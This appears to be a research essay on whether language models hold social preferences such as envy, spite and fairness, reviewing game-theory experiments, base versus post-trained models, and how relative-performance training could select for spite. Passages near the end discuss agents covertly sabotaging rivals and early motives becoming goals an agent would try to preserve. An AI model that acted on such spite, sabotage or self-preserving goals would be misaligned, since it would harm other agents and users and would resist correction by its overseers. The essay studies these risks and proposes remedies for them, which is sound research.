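The persona itself may explain the responders' choices, though. A selfish person should accept €8, while someone who wants to hurt the proposer could reject it. The highest level of selfishness called for both self-interest and harm, so it gave responders reasons to accept and to reject. This would explain why acceptance first rose and then fell as selfishness increased. In a test with five models, Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each level implied for the payoffs, and acceptance then rose with selfishness.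 Their 2025 working paper describes the original patterns as "prompt-driven regularities rather than genuine motivational processes".

Models given a persona can work out what a selfish or inequality-seeking player would do, so a model that behaves differently by default may still understand the game. The persona results also make default behaviour harder to interpret, because any hint of a role or goal, such as the instruction to maximise profit in the auction experiments, can change a model's choice.

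### Framing effects in people

A defender of model preferences can point out that people's choices change with wording too. People playing the dictator game respond to the word "steal", and people tend to favour an option presented as the status quo. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found the status quo effect in a 1988 experiment in which people divided a safety budget between cars and highways. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* repeated the task with five models. Calling a division the status quo multiplied the odds of choosing it over another option by about 1.4 for GPT-4o and 2.5 for GPT-4. If such effects don't stop us from saying people have preferences, they shouldn't automatically rule out preferences in models.

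The comparison works well when the new words carry information. A dictator can learn from "Steal" how others would judge the choice, and a model may infer from "Cooperate" what the other player expects. An agent with a stable wish to follow norms could react to both words. On this view, changing the labels to Circle and Square removed a reason to cooperate, and the models may still have had a preference.

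But people's choices also pass tests that models have mostly failed. Abels and colleagues note that researchers trust the human versions of these instruments because people's scores are reliable and predict what they do when real money is at stake. The three models without personas seemed to show equal concern for both players on the same kind of instrument, but almost none in the games.

People also have preferences before the game begins. A participant who plays a ruthless character still takes home the money, and can drop the role if it costs too much. A model usually starts each game afresh, and its payoffs and role are only text in the prompt. The price test is therefore weaker for models, because it measures how they respond to a description of a cost.

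We don't yet know whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are. Neither Lekeas and Stamatopoulos nor Abels and colleagues gave their prompts to human subjects. A fair comparison would involve giving models and people the same set of wordings and measuring how much of the variation in each group's choices comes from the wording and how much from the payoffs.

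## Imitation of humans and the effect of post-training

Developers train language models on text that people wrote, so a simple explanation for any social preference in a model is that it came from that text. This explanation depends on three claims:

- Human text records envy, spite and fairness.
- A model that learns to predict this text learns how envious, spiteful and fair people behave.
- After post-training, the model still behaves that way when it makes its own choices.

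Human text contains plenty of envy and spite, but people don't write about their choices in proportion to how often they make them. A player in the dictator game who keeps the money has little reason to mention it, while a great deal of writing tells people to share. A model could therefore predict text well and still learn the norm, an equal split, instead of the average human gift of 28 per cent. If imitation means copying what people recommend rather than what they do, it would give a model a taste for fairness but hardly any spite.

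### What imitation predicts

A model that copies human behaviour should reject low offers about as often as people do and overbid in second-price auctions. It should also show more envy than guilt, if that is the human pattern. These tendencies should be strongest in base models. Models from different developers should behave alike, because developers train them on much the same text.

The table compares people with language models in four situations.

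| Behaviour | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share accepted in an ultimatum game | About 24%, implied by the average alpha | Lower in four of six models |
| Average gift as dictator | 28% | About half in many models, nothing in a few |
| Errors in second-price auctions | 92% are overbids | Mostly underbids in three of five models |
| Cooperation when partners are shuffled | Falls from 56% to 29% | Falls by 5 points at most |

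The last row comes from *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026). People cooperated much less without a fixed partner, but Qwen cooperated in every round either way, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

Other comparisons with human data give similar results. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, three of the four models gave more than people did as dictators, and three of the four would accept less than people would as responders. These choices suggest more guilt and less envy than people show.

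One result fits imitation better. People reject more unfair offers when they are sad or disgusted, and Tak and colleagues found that most models did the same when a prompt put them in such a mood. They suggest this may be because the training data covers the ultimatum game, and how emotions affect play, well. If so, the models have learned from studies how people in these moods behave and can act it out on request.

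### Base models in dictator and ultimatum games

These comparisons mostly involve post-trained models, and post-training may have removed what the models learned from human text. Testing base models would help settle this, but very few researchers have had them play dictator or ultimatum games.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked OpenAI models to complete a sentence about whether, for example, Ms. Huang accepted Mr. Wagner's offer of $4 out of $10, and repeated this for 10,000 pairs of names. The largest model they tested on this task followed the human pattern, rarely accepting $0 or $1 on a character's behalf and almost always accepting $5 or more. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. The largest model also treated men and women differently. At an offer of $2, men accepted 60 per cent of the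 time when a woman made the offer, and women accepted 20 per cent of the time when a man did.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn how people respond to unfair offers. But OpenAI had trained these models to follow instructions, so they were not base models. Aher and colleagues also prompted each model for a named person's decision, not the model's own. They warn that the training data almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments being simulated. They wrote new versions of the other three experiments in the study, but not of the ultimatum game.

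In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) compared GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions with base models that lacked this training. They turned the games into short stories, such as one about a wealthy man deciding how much to share with a friend, and had the models choose between a generous, an equal and a stingy split. Larger instruction-trained models were more likely than smaller ones to recommend equal splits and to reject stingy offers, while size made little difference among the base models. Chan and colleagues conclude that instruction training plays a crucial role. If the models had learned fairness from text alone, the larger base models should have shown it too.

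But in their ultimatum game, unlike the usual one, the proposer kept their share even if the responder rejected the offer. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting a share s then raises the responder's utility by (1 + α)s compared with rejecting it, so an envious responder has even more reason to accept than a selfish one. A spiteful responder should accept too, because rejecting does the proposer no harm. The larger models' rejections must therefore have come from something else, such as pride or a rule against tolerating unfairness.

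The flat results for base models are also hard to interpret. A base model that couldn't process the multiple-choice format would choose haphazardly at any size, whatever it had learned about fairness. The GPT-3 models are several generations old, and no comparable test of current base models appears to have been published.

### Predicting what people do

There is much more evidence on how well base models predict people's choices. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value over time. In the others, people decided whether to trust a seller, haggled over a price, or played a repeated prisoner's dilemma or coordination game. Their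 opponents were language models or followed moves generated by GPT-4, though participants weren't told this for certain.

The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and read off the probability it assigned to each possible answer. They then calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with what people did. They excluded pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or neither predicted people at all well, leaving 235 of a possible 480 comparisons. The base model did better in 213 of them.

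| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Trusting a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The prompt format does not explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one when both versions received plain text and when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

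The last two rows, which come from separate data sets, show the opposite result. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32, but from the second round onwards base models predicted better in 82 and post-trained models in 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes a model towards what people approve of, which helps it predict people when they behave as theory recommends but hurts once they start to bluff, retaliate or return favours.

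That explanation combines two different standards. Raters may approve of cooperation and fairness, but Shapira and colleagues measure "normative" behaviour in one-shot games against equilibrium play, which is not always the kinder choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is to defect. Post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games were closer to equilibrium than base models' (an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.28).

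Base models also predict people better outside games. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base versions in almost every comparison, and the gap grew from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5 even as the base models improved. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training and 0.14 for reasoning training. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, which could make them worse at predicting people, but Binz and colleagues found this was not the only cause.

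### Why predicting retaliation is different from retaliating

These studies support the claim that models learn about human behaviour from text. They don't show that base models are envious or spiteful, because a model can predict that a person will retaliate without retaliating itself. For example, GPT-4 correctly predicted that people would give less if they could also take, but this isn't evidence of how much GPT-4 itself would give.

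The difference is smaller for a base model, which acts by continuing a text. If the text describes a person who has just received an insulting offer, and the model assigns a 40 per cent probability to a rejection, it will write a rejection in 40 per cent of its continuations. Its behaviour then matches its prediction for that character. The same model should write something else if the text describes a saint or an automated trading program.

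Shapira and colleagues' measure also doesn't show how often base models would reject an offer. A correlation doesn't change if every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose people reject low offers 60 per cent of the time and high offers 10 per cent. A model that gives rejection probabilities of 6 and 1 per cent correlates with their decisions as well as one that gives 60 and 10, but it would almost never reject an offer. To test imitation, we would need to compare the average probabilities as well as the correlations.

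Rejecting an offer in the bargaining game isn't necessarily a sign of envy either, because in most rounds the player can hope for a better offer in the next one. Rejection leaves both players with nothing only in the last round, which works like an ultimatum game.

### How rewards change an imitated choice

Shapira and colleagues link their result to a formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Besides rewarding a model for preferred answers, developers usually penalise it for moving too far from where it started. The best policy under these rules gives each answer a probability proportional to

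original probability × e^(r/c)

where r is the answer's reward and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially rejects a low offer 40 per cent of the time, accepting earns one more unit of reward than rejecting, and c is 0.5. The odds of accepting are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the rejection rate falls to 8 per cent. If raters liked both answers equally, it would stay at 40 per cent.

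The formula implies that a preference learned from text should survive wherever raters don't care about it. Raters have probably seen many conversations about fairness and revenge but few sealed bids, so human-like overbidding should have survived better than human-like rejection of unfair offers. Yet most of the models that made errors in second-price auctions underbid. The instruction to maximise profit may have hidden some spite, and training on one kind of answer can also affect other kinds. Still, the auctions give little evidence that models inherited a wish to hurt the winner.

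Shapira and colleagues also argue that post-training changes which behaviour a model expresses without destroying its knowledge of the alternatives. If post-training had simply damaged the model, predictions should have become worse everywhere, including in one-shot games. Zhang and colleagues' study of the internal features of a post-trained Llama model supports this argument. The model gave away nearly half the money by default in the dictator game, but of the features they linked to strategy in its choices, 67 per cent concerned self-interest and 33 per cent fairness.

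### Cooperation at three stages of training

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, observed models as they played instead of asking them to predict. They tested each of seven families of open-weight models at three stages: the base model, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

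The table shows results from two of the games, both measured with 40 visible rounds, and the average effect of the longer history in the six games with two possible actions. The public goods figures are ordered from the lowest cost of contributing to the highest. The donation game figures are ordered from the largest benefit to the other players to the smallest, while the donor's cost stays the same.

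| Stage | Contributions to public good (%) | Donations (%) | Effect of longer history (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8 to 57.2 | 54.3 to 54.3 | −1.2 |
| After demonstrations | 43.2 to 33.7 | 15.9 to 13.4 | −8.1 |
| After preferences or rewards | 42.2 to 31.4 | 11.7 to 8.7 | −10.9 |

Post-trained models cooperated less than base models, and the difference grew when models saw more history. Most of the decline came with training on demonstrations. The further decline after preference or reward training was small enough to be due to chance. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the opinions that models express. Demonstrations set a model's values, and commonly used preference data barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in those data express similar values. Preference data deliberately built so that the two answers expressed very different values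 did override what the demonstrations had taught.

Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model cooperates less after a partner defects, the partner has a reason to cooperate less too, and cooperation breaks down. People also contribute less over time in response to others who give less. If post-trained models behave similarly, a human-like pattern became stronger after post-training, which is the opposite of what imitation predicts.

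This result is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that base models were better at predicting how people react to past rounds, though the two seem to conflict. A base model can predict how a person would respond to 40 rounds of play without responding that way when the prompt makes it a player. The models may also differ, since the ones in *COOPSHIFT* had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote a reason before choosing.

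The base models' higher cooperation may also be partly due to confusion. They donated about 54 per cent of the time, close to chance, regardless of how much the donation was worth. They weren't choosing at random in every game, though. When one volunteer could provide a benefit for the whole group, they volunteered 81 per cent of the time at the lowest cost and 70 per cent at the highest.

### Why less cooperation is not spite

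A player who keeps their money in a public goods game earns more in that round, so self-interest is enough to explain the choice. Spite would be a reason to withhold money even if contributing cost the player nothing.

The donation game is another test for spite, because the cost to the donor stays fixed while the benefit to the others varies. If a donation costs c and the other players receive Rc in total, a spiteful agent treats it as costing c(1 + wR), where w is the weight it places against their payoff, so it should give less as R grows. The post-trained models instead gave slightly more, which could reflect a little concern for the others or an interest in keeping a profitable exchange going.

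In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the player who claimed it and minus a penalty for the other. A low claim is therefore an easy way to hurt the other player. On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible claim to 100 for the highest, base models averaged about 40, while models from the two post-trained stages averaged 67 and 62. If post-training had made the models more spiteful or more eager to finish ahead, their claims should have fallen.

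Some evidence suggests that models may retaliate against stingy partners. Liu and colleagues told models that a public goods game was in its last round, when contributing could no longer bring any future benefit. Showing the models what had happened earlier still lowered their contributions by 16 points after training on demonstrations and by 12 points after the later training, although the second figure varied widely between model families. But the models earned more by contributing less, and we don't know whether they would have retaliated if it had lowered their own earnings.

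### Differences between developers

If shared human text were the main influence, models from different developers should make similar choices. In some games they do. The 25 models Affonso tested, from seven developers, were about equally good at coordinating and at reasoning several steps ahead. But their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and depended more on the developer than on the model's size or generation.

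Anthropic's four largest models all had rates between 69 and 71.5 per cent. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, while OpenAI's fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. The written record of human behaviour can't have changed enough between releases to explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

In the last round of a ten-round game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in more than half of cases until then, never cooperated. People usually cooperate between 10 and 20 per cent of the time in the last round, so neither model behaved much like a person.

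Differences between developers may not come only from post-training, however, because companies also choose different pretraining data and model sizes. Cooperation rates also vary widely among models from the same company. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time even though the smaller GPT-5 models hardly ever did. Affonso did not have base versions to compare, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the variation comes from post-training.

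*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions that set cultural norms against personal preferences. Post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to put personal preference first, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral follow norms more. Different companies' post-training can therefore shift the same kind of judgement in opposite directions.

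Dictator games also show differences between developers' models. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), most models' offers centred on an equal split. DeepSeek and Claude almost never departed from it. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more likely to keep the money. Larger sums made the models more generous.

Developers can also use post-training to give a model a chosen preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied attitudes to financial risk in twelve models. All were risk averse, but the degree varied between companies. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model towards several levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched each target. They did not compare base and post-trained versions, and risk aversion is not a social preference, but the result shows that a model's final preferences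 can depend very little on the text it first learned from.

### How much of the imitation hypothesis survives

Pretraining data can still affect how a model behaves after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added text about well-behaved AI systems to one model's pretraining data and compared it with a model trained without that text. After the same post-training, the first model chose misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time and the second 34 per cent.

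But models didn't always imitate the text they were trained on. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also gave fewer misaligned answers after post-training than the ordinary model, although other ways of adding such text made misalignment worse. The study also varied the training text about AI, not the text about people. A model trained to act as an AI assistant may draw more on descriptions of assistants than on stories about jealous neighbours.

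The evidence is strongest that models learn how envious, spiteful and fair people behave. Models can predict this behavior and act it out when a prompt describes a suitable character. The evidence that deployed models behave this way by default is much weaker. They are often more generous than people as dictators and less demanding as responders, and their cooperation depends heavily on who trained them. Their many equal splits could come from imitating human norms or from training on polite demonstrations. No base-model results so far suggest that models inherit a willingness to give up some of their own payoff to hurt somebody.

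*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers a way to separate these explanations. It studies reasoning errors by training different base models on each other's instruction data. If models with the same base share an error, it probably comes from pretraining, and if models with the same instruction data share it, it comes from post-training. The paper traces these errors mainly to pretraining. Researchers could study social preferences the same way by training two base models on each of two sets of demonstrations, then giving all four resulting models a standard ultimatum game and a chance to pay to destroy another player's money. Comparing them with the original base models would show whether the demonstrations had created a preference, removed one or left it unchanged.

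## Why selection on relative performance could favour spite

An agent could become spiteful without reading about spite if training keeps the agents that outscore their rivals. Lowering a rival's score then helps an agent as much as raising its own. Biologists and economists studied this kind of selection long before anyone trained language models. In their models, whether harming a rival is advantageous depends on how many rivals there are, what they can observe and how they react.

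### Selection in a small population

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that selection in a finite population favours players who lower their competitors' payoffs as well as raising their own. The effect grows as the population shrinks. Suppose one of N players tries something new. It spreads if that player does better than the others, so selection favours a high value of

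own payoff − average payoff of the other N − 1 players

Suppose an act lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and one rival's by 3. With N players, the others' average payoff falls by 3/(N − 1), so the actor's payoff relative to that average changes by 3/(N − 1) − 1. The act therefore raises the actor's relative payoff with two or three players, leaves it unchanged with four and lowers it with five or more.

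This selection puts a weight of w = 1/(N − 1) on each rival's loss in the spiteful utility x − wy. The same weight determines when a responder should reject an ultimatum offer. Accepting a share s raises her own payoff by s and the others' average by (1 − s)/(N − 1), which improves her relative position only if s is above 1/N, so she should reject any share below that.

| Players | w | Relative gain from the harmful act | Refuses offers below (%) |
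|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | −0.67 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.97 | 1 |

With four players, the threshold is close to the 24 per cent implied by the average human alpha. An agent that rejects an offer of a fifth of the money could therefore have learned to do so from people or from competing in a small group. Its behaviour when ahead would help to distinguish the two, because selection on relative payoff produces no guilt. An agent selected this way would keep everything as a dictator, and would pay to extend its lead if the price were low enough.

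The weight w never exceeds 1, so this selection favours a preference for relative standing but no spite beyond that. A larger population doesn't weaken selection for acts that harm every rival, though, because an act that lowers every rival's payoff by 3 lowers their average by 3 whatever N is.

Other models give similar results. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries, and finds that selection makes them reject more of the possible peaceful divisions and fight instead. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* finds that extortionate strategies, which guarantee that a player does better than its opponent, can be stable if the population is below a critical size.

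### Spite as a commitment

Selection can also favour spite when it rewards only a player's own payoff, because spite can make others back down. In the game of Chicken, for example, two players want a prize worth 4. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes it all. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both fight, they lose 1 each.

A self-interested player who is sure her rival will fight yields, since 0 is better than −1. A spiteful player compares −1 + w for fighting with −4w for yielding, and fights if w is above 0.2. She also fights if she expects her rival to yield. A self-interested rival who knows she will fight either way yields, and the spiteful player gets 4. Two self-interested players each earn only two-thirds of a point on average in the symmetric equilibrium, where each fights two-thirds of the time. But two spiteful players always fight, and each loses 1.

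Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach. Players inherit preferences and act on them, but only their material payoffs determine how many copies they leave. A player can therefore value a rival's loss for its own sake, although selection keeps that preference only because it earns the player more money or food.

Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, analyses a less extreme game, in which two people fish in the same lake. A player who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². The more one player fishes, the less the other earns per unit of effort. Alger compares self-interested players with players whose w is 0.5. The table adds a milder type and shows what the player in each row earns when both players know each other's preferences.

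| Player's w | Rival's w = 0 | Rival's w = 0.2 | Rival's w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.00 | 15.58 | 14.98 |
| 0.2 | 16.07 | 15.63 | 14.99 |
| 0.5 | 16.02 | 15.53 | 14.81 |

When two self-interested players meet, each puts in an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, with a w of 0.5, she puts in about 4.52 and her self-interested rival cuts back to 3.87. She earns slightly more than before, and he earns about 1 less. Spiteful players can therefore invade a self-interested population. Players stop gaining from additional spite when everyone has a w of 0.2, and they all then earn less than if nobody were spiteful.

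The kind of game determines the direction of the effect. Let k be the amount by which a unit of the rival's effort changes the return on one's own, which is −0.5 in the fishing game. The stable weight on the other's payoff is then

k/(2 − k)

This value is −0.2 for the fishing game, but +0.33 when k is 0.5 and the players gain from working together. Selection favours spite when one player's effort makes effort less worthwhile for the other, as in Chicken, and altruism when one player's effort encourages the other's.

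Helmut Bester and Werner Güth introduced this model in 1998. They did not allow negative weights, so they found altruism in cooperative games and self-interest in competitive ones. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov allowed negative weights in 2000 and found that spite was stable in the competitive games. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel then proved in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2006) that a population starting with every degree of altruism and spite converges to the stable level of spite, at least when the rivalry is a little weaker than in the fishing example.

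They also explain why some spite nearly always benefits a player in such games. A slightly spiteful player's effort is still close to the level that would earn her the most, so she loses almost nothing by deviating from it, and she gains more than she loses when her rival responds by reducing his effort. But other biases have the same effect. In the same game, Heifetz and colleagues find that selection favours players who overestimate the return on their own effort. An agent that becomes more aggressive in training may therefore have become overconfident rather than spiteful.

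### What rivals need to know

Commitment works only if the rival reacts to it. Suppose a self-interested player in the fishing game can't tell that he faces someone with a w of 0.5, and keeps his effort at 4. She raises hers to 4.5 and earns 15.75, less than the 16 she would have earned without spite. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* finds that only selfish preferences are stable when players lack this information. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya for the general point that selection does not favour concern with others' payoffs if nobody can observe it.

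An earlier paper by Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel shows that payoff-maximising behaviour need not prevail even when players observe each other's preferences imperfectly. In a long interaction, a rival could also adjust to what the other player does. For AI agents, this could happen within one long game or over many rounds of training against the same opponent. But an opponent that meets the agent once and knows nothing about it has no reason to yield.

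Schaffer's result does not depend on observation. If training keeps whichever agent finishes furthest ahead, secret sabotage works as well as open sabotage, and may work better because nobody retaliates. Rewarding agents for their own payoff instead would remove this incentive, but not the advantage of a visible commitment.

### Four routes and their remedies

The Center on Long-Term Risk applies these ideas to machine learning and describes four ways training might produce spite. The table pairs each with the proposed change to training that addresses it most directly.

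| Route | How it could arise | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Other agents give in to an agent that is willing to bear the costs of conflict | Remove games like Chicken from training |
| Direct proxy for reward | Harming others raises the agent's score, whether or not they react | Select on absolute performance and replace zero-sum games |
| Inference from humans | Demonstrations or feedback contain retaliation that does not benefit the person retaliating | Instruct the people giving demonstrations and filter the data |
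| Faulty generalisation | A useful habit, such as punishing cheats, extends too far | Search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses |

Another proposal is to give agents some reward for benefiting others, which would offset whatever rewards spite.

Faulty generalisation could happen even if training went well. Suppose agents in a repeated game learn to cooperate, and each would respond to a single defection by defecting for ever. Since nobody defects, no agent ever carries out the threat, so its harshness never lowers their rewards and training doesn't soften it. A desire for defectors to suffer might also be easier for a network to learn than a calculation of which punishments will deter them. People seem to have a similar problem. According to a review that the Center cites, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again, and match the punishment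 to the offence more than to its deterrent value.

The remedies could have drawbacks. An agent that never punishes is easy to exploit, so developers would need to distinguish spite from justified deterrence, and the Center acknowledges that good tests for this don't exist yet. Some training schemes also need zero-sum games, such as debate, in which two models argue opposite sides so that a human judge can spot their errors. Developers are unlikely to adopt any remedy that makes their models much less capable.

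An AI with good aims might get worse deals if its rivals learned that it was not spiteful. The Center expects this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how the AI was trained. But that also weakens the case for worrying about spite as a commitment, because training was unlikely to favour it for that purpose if rivals couldn't observe it. The case for removing relative scoring is stronger, because such scoring can reward harm whatever rivals know about the agent.

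### How tournaments reward harm

Researchers often compare strategies for games by running a round-robin tournament, in which every entry plays every other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld argues that ranking the entries gives their designers a reason to harm opponents. He imagines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player occasionally gets a chance to make its opponent lose 100 points, without being detected or losing any points itself. A player who wants points has no reason to do this, but one who wants a high rank always should, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

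The incentive for spite depends on who is competing for the top places. With two entrants, the tournament is a pure contest, while in a large field, a randomly chosen opponent probably isn't a close rival. But a large field does not always remove the incentive. Suppose an agent has 50 points, one rival has 51 and 98 others have fewer than 45. If the agent gives up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 3, it moves ahead by 49 to 48. Schaffer's measure compares the agent with the average of the others, not with the leader, so by that measure the same act would lower the agent's relative standing in any group larger than four.

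Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants into two groups. Every strategy in group A plays every strategy in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. A strategy is then never ranked against its opponents, so it can't improve its rank by harming them.

Splitting the entrants into two groups provides less information about each strategy. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents instead of 39. (Oesterheld gives 19, but each entrant plays all 20 members of the other group.) Outsiders could also undo the split by combining the published scores or running a full round-robin themselves. If people paid attention to the resulting table, designers would again have a reason to submit spiteful strategies. Publishing only the two rankings would make this harder, but it would hide whether the runner-up almost won.

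In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting AI systems on their performance relative to others, or training them to compete for a limited resource, could favour aggression, vengefulness and spite towards outsiders. Selection also continues after training, because developers and users keep some models and discard others. According to the report, it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance.

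### Zero-sum rewards, top scorers and group-relative training

"Relative performance" can describe several training methods that create quite different incentives. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Putting y = −x into the spiteful utility gives

x − wy = (1 + w)x

In a zero-sum game, an agent that enjoys its opponent's loss ranks every outcome in the same order as one that only wants points. Zero-sum training rewards both equally, so it neither selects for spite over self-interest nor removes existing spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that a network might learn to value the opponent's loss because that loss reliably accompanies reward. The rewards alone can't determine whether this happens, because it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

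Choosing the top scorer among interacting agents creates a stronger incentive when the underlying game is not zero-sum. Both players might be able to earn 10 points by cooperating, but an agent that wins by 6 to 2 survives and one that draws at 10 may not. Here the selection rule favours giving up points to hurt a rival, which a self-interested points-maximiser would refuse to do. (Rewarding only the winner also encourages gambling, so an agent selected this way may take reckless risks without any wish to harm.)

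Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, sounds similar but usually creates no such incentive. The model makes several attempts at one task, such as a mathematics problem. The training program scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average and makes the above-average attempts more likely in future. With G attempts, an attempt's score minus the group average equals

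(G − 1)/G × (own score − average score of the other attempts)

Apart from the constant in front, this is Schaffer's relative payoff. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction. Unlike in Schaffer's setting, nothing the model writes in one attempt can make another attempt worse, so an attempt can beat the average only by scoring higher itself. The average indicates how hard the task was.

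That changes if the attempts interact. Suppose two copies of a model play the same game and the training program treats their scores as one group. If one copy gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3, they score −1 and −3. The harmful act scores above the group average of −2, so training reinforces it even though both copies lost points. A developer could avoid this by comparing copies that played the same role in separate matches. The act would then score −1 against 0 for a copy that left its opponent alone, and training would discourage it. Like Oesterheld's two groups, this arrangement never compares an agent with the opponent it can harm.

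### Learning to compete without valuing harm

The main objection to all these arguments is that an agent can learn to compete where competing is rewarded without valuing a rival's loss anywhere else. A chess player can try to ruin her opponent's position and still be friendly to him after the game. A language model receives a description of each task, so it could learn to undermine opponents in games it has to win and to ignore or help others in other tasks.

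The theory of evolving preferences gives this objection some support. In the simple models above, players face only one kind of game, so a preference for harming rivals and a rule for playing that game lead to the same behaviour. But an agent that played both the fishing game and a teamwork game would do best with some spite in the first and some altruism in the second. If it can tell the games apart, selection favours a rule that depends on the game over any fixed value of w.

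A general taste for harm is more likely if the agent can't tell the games apart, if nearly all its training is competitive, or if a simple motive is easier to learn than one that applies only under certain conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that motives formed early in training might become lasting goals that the agent would try to preserve. It isn't confident that this happens, or that developers could predict which early motives would last. If the final goals don't depend much on early training, the reward used at the end of training would matter more than whether the agent had played competitive games earlier.

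These possibilities lead to different predictions for an agent trained to win. Suppose the agent is placed in a new game, is told that only its own points are rewarded, and can give up one point to remove several from an opponent that can't respond. It should keep its point if it has learned when competing is rewarded, but give it up if it has come to value a lead or a rival's loss, as long as the sacrifice is small enough.

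## What competitively trained agents have learned

Researchers could test whether competitive training makes agents spiteful by training two groups that differ only in their reward. One group would earn more when a rival lost, and the other would be rewarded only for its own payoff. Both would then face new choices in which harming another player earns nothing. If the first group did more harm there, it would have learned more than how to win the original game. No known study runs this whole test, but several run parts of it.

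### Agents with envy and guilt built in

The oldest of these studies, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), trained small neural networks by trial and error in simple video games. Each agent earned a point for every apple it ate, and the Fehr-Schmidt penalties were subtracted from that reward. Some agents lost points for having less than others, and some for having more.

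Three of the games imitate dictator experiments. Two agents eat apples in separate rooms, and one of them has a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Left agent sends its uneaten apples to the right room | Agents with guilt |
| Give | Twice as many on the left | Left agent adds apples to the right room at no cost | Agents with guilt |
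| Take | Twice as many on the left | Right agent removes the left agent's uneaten apples | Agents with envy |

The Take game is a money-burning experiment in which an agent can press a button to destroy its neighbour's apples without gaining any. Agents rewarded only for their own apples left the button alone, as a selfish player would. Hughes and colleagues wrote envy into the reward of the other agents, so training rewarded them for pressing the button, and they did not acquire the preference by competing. The game also can't distinguish envy from competitiveness, because it gives the button only to the poorer agent. If the richer agent had the button, it would press it if it were competitive but ignore it if it were only envious.

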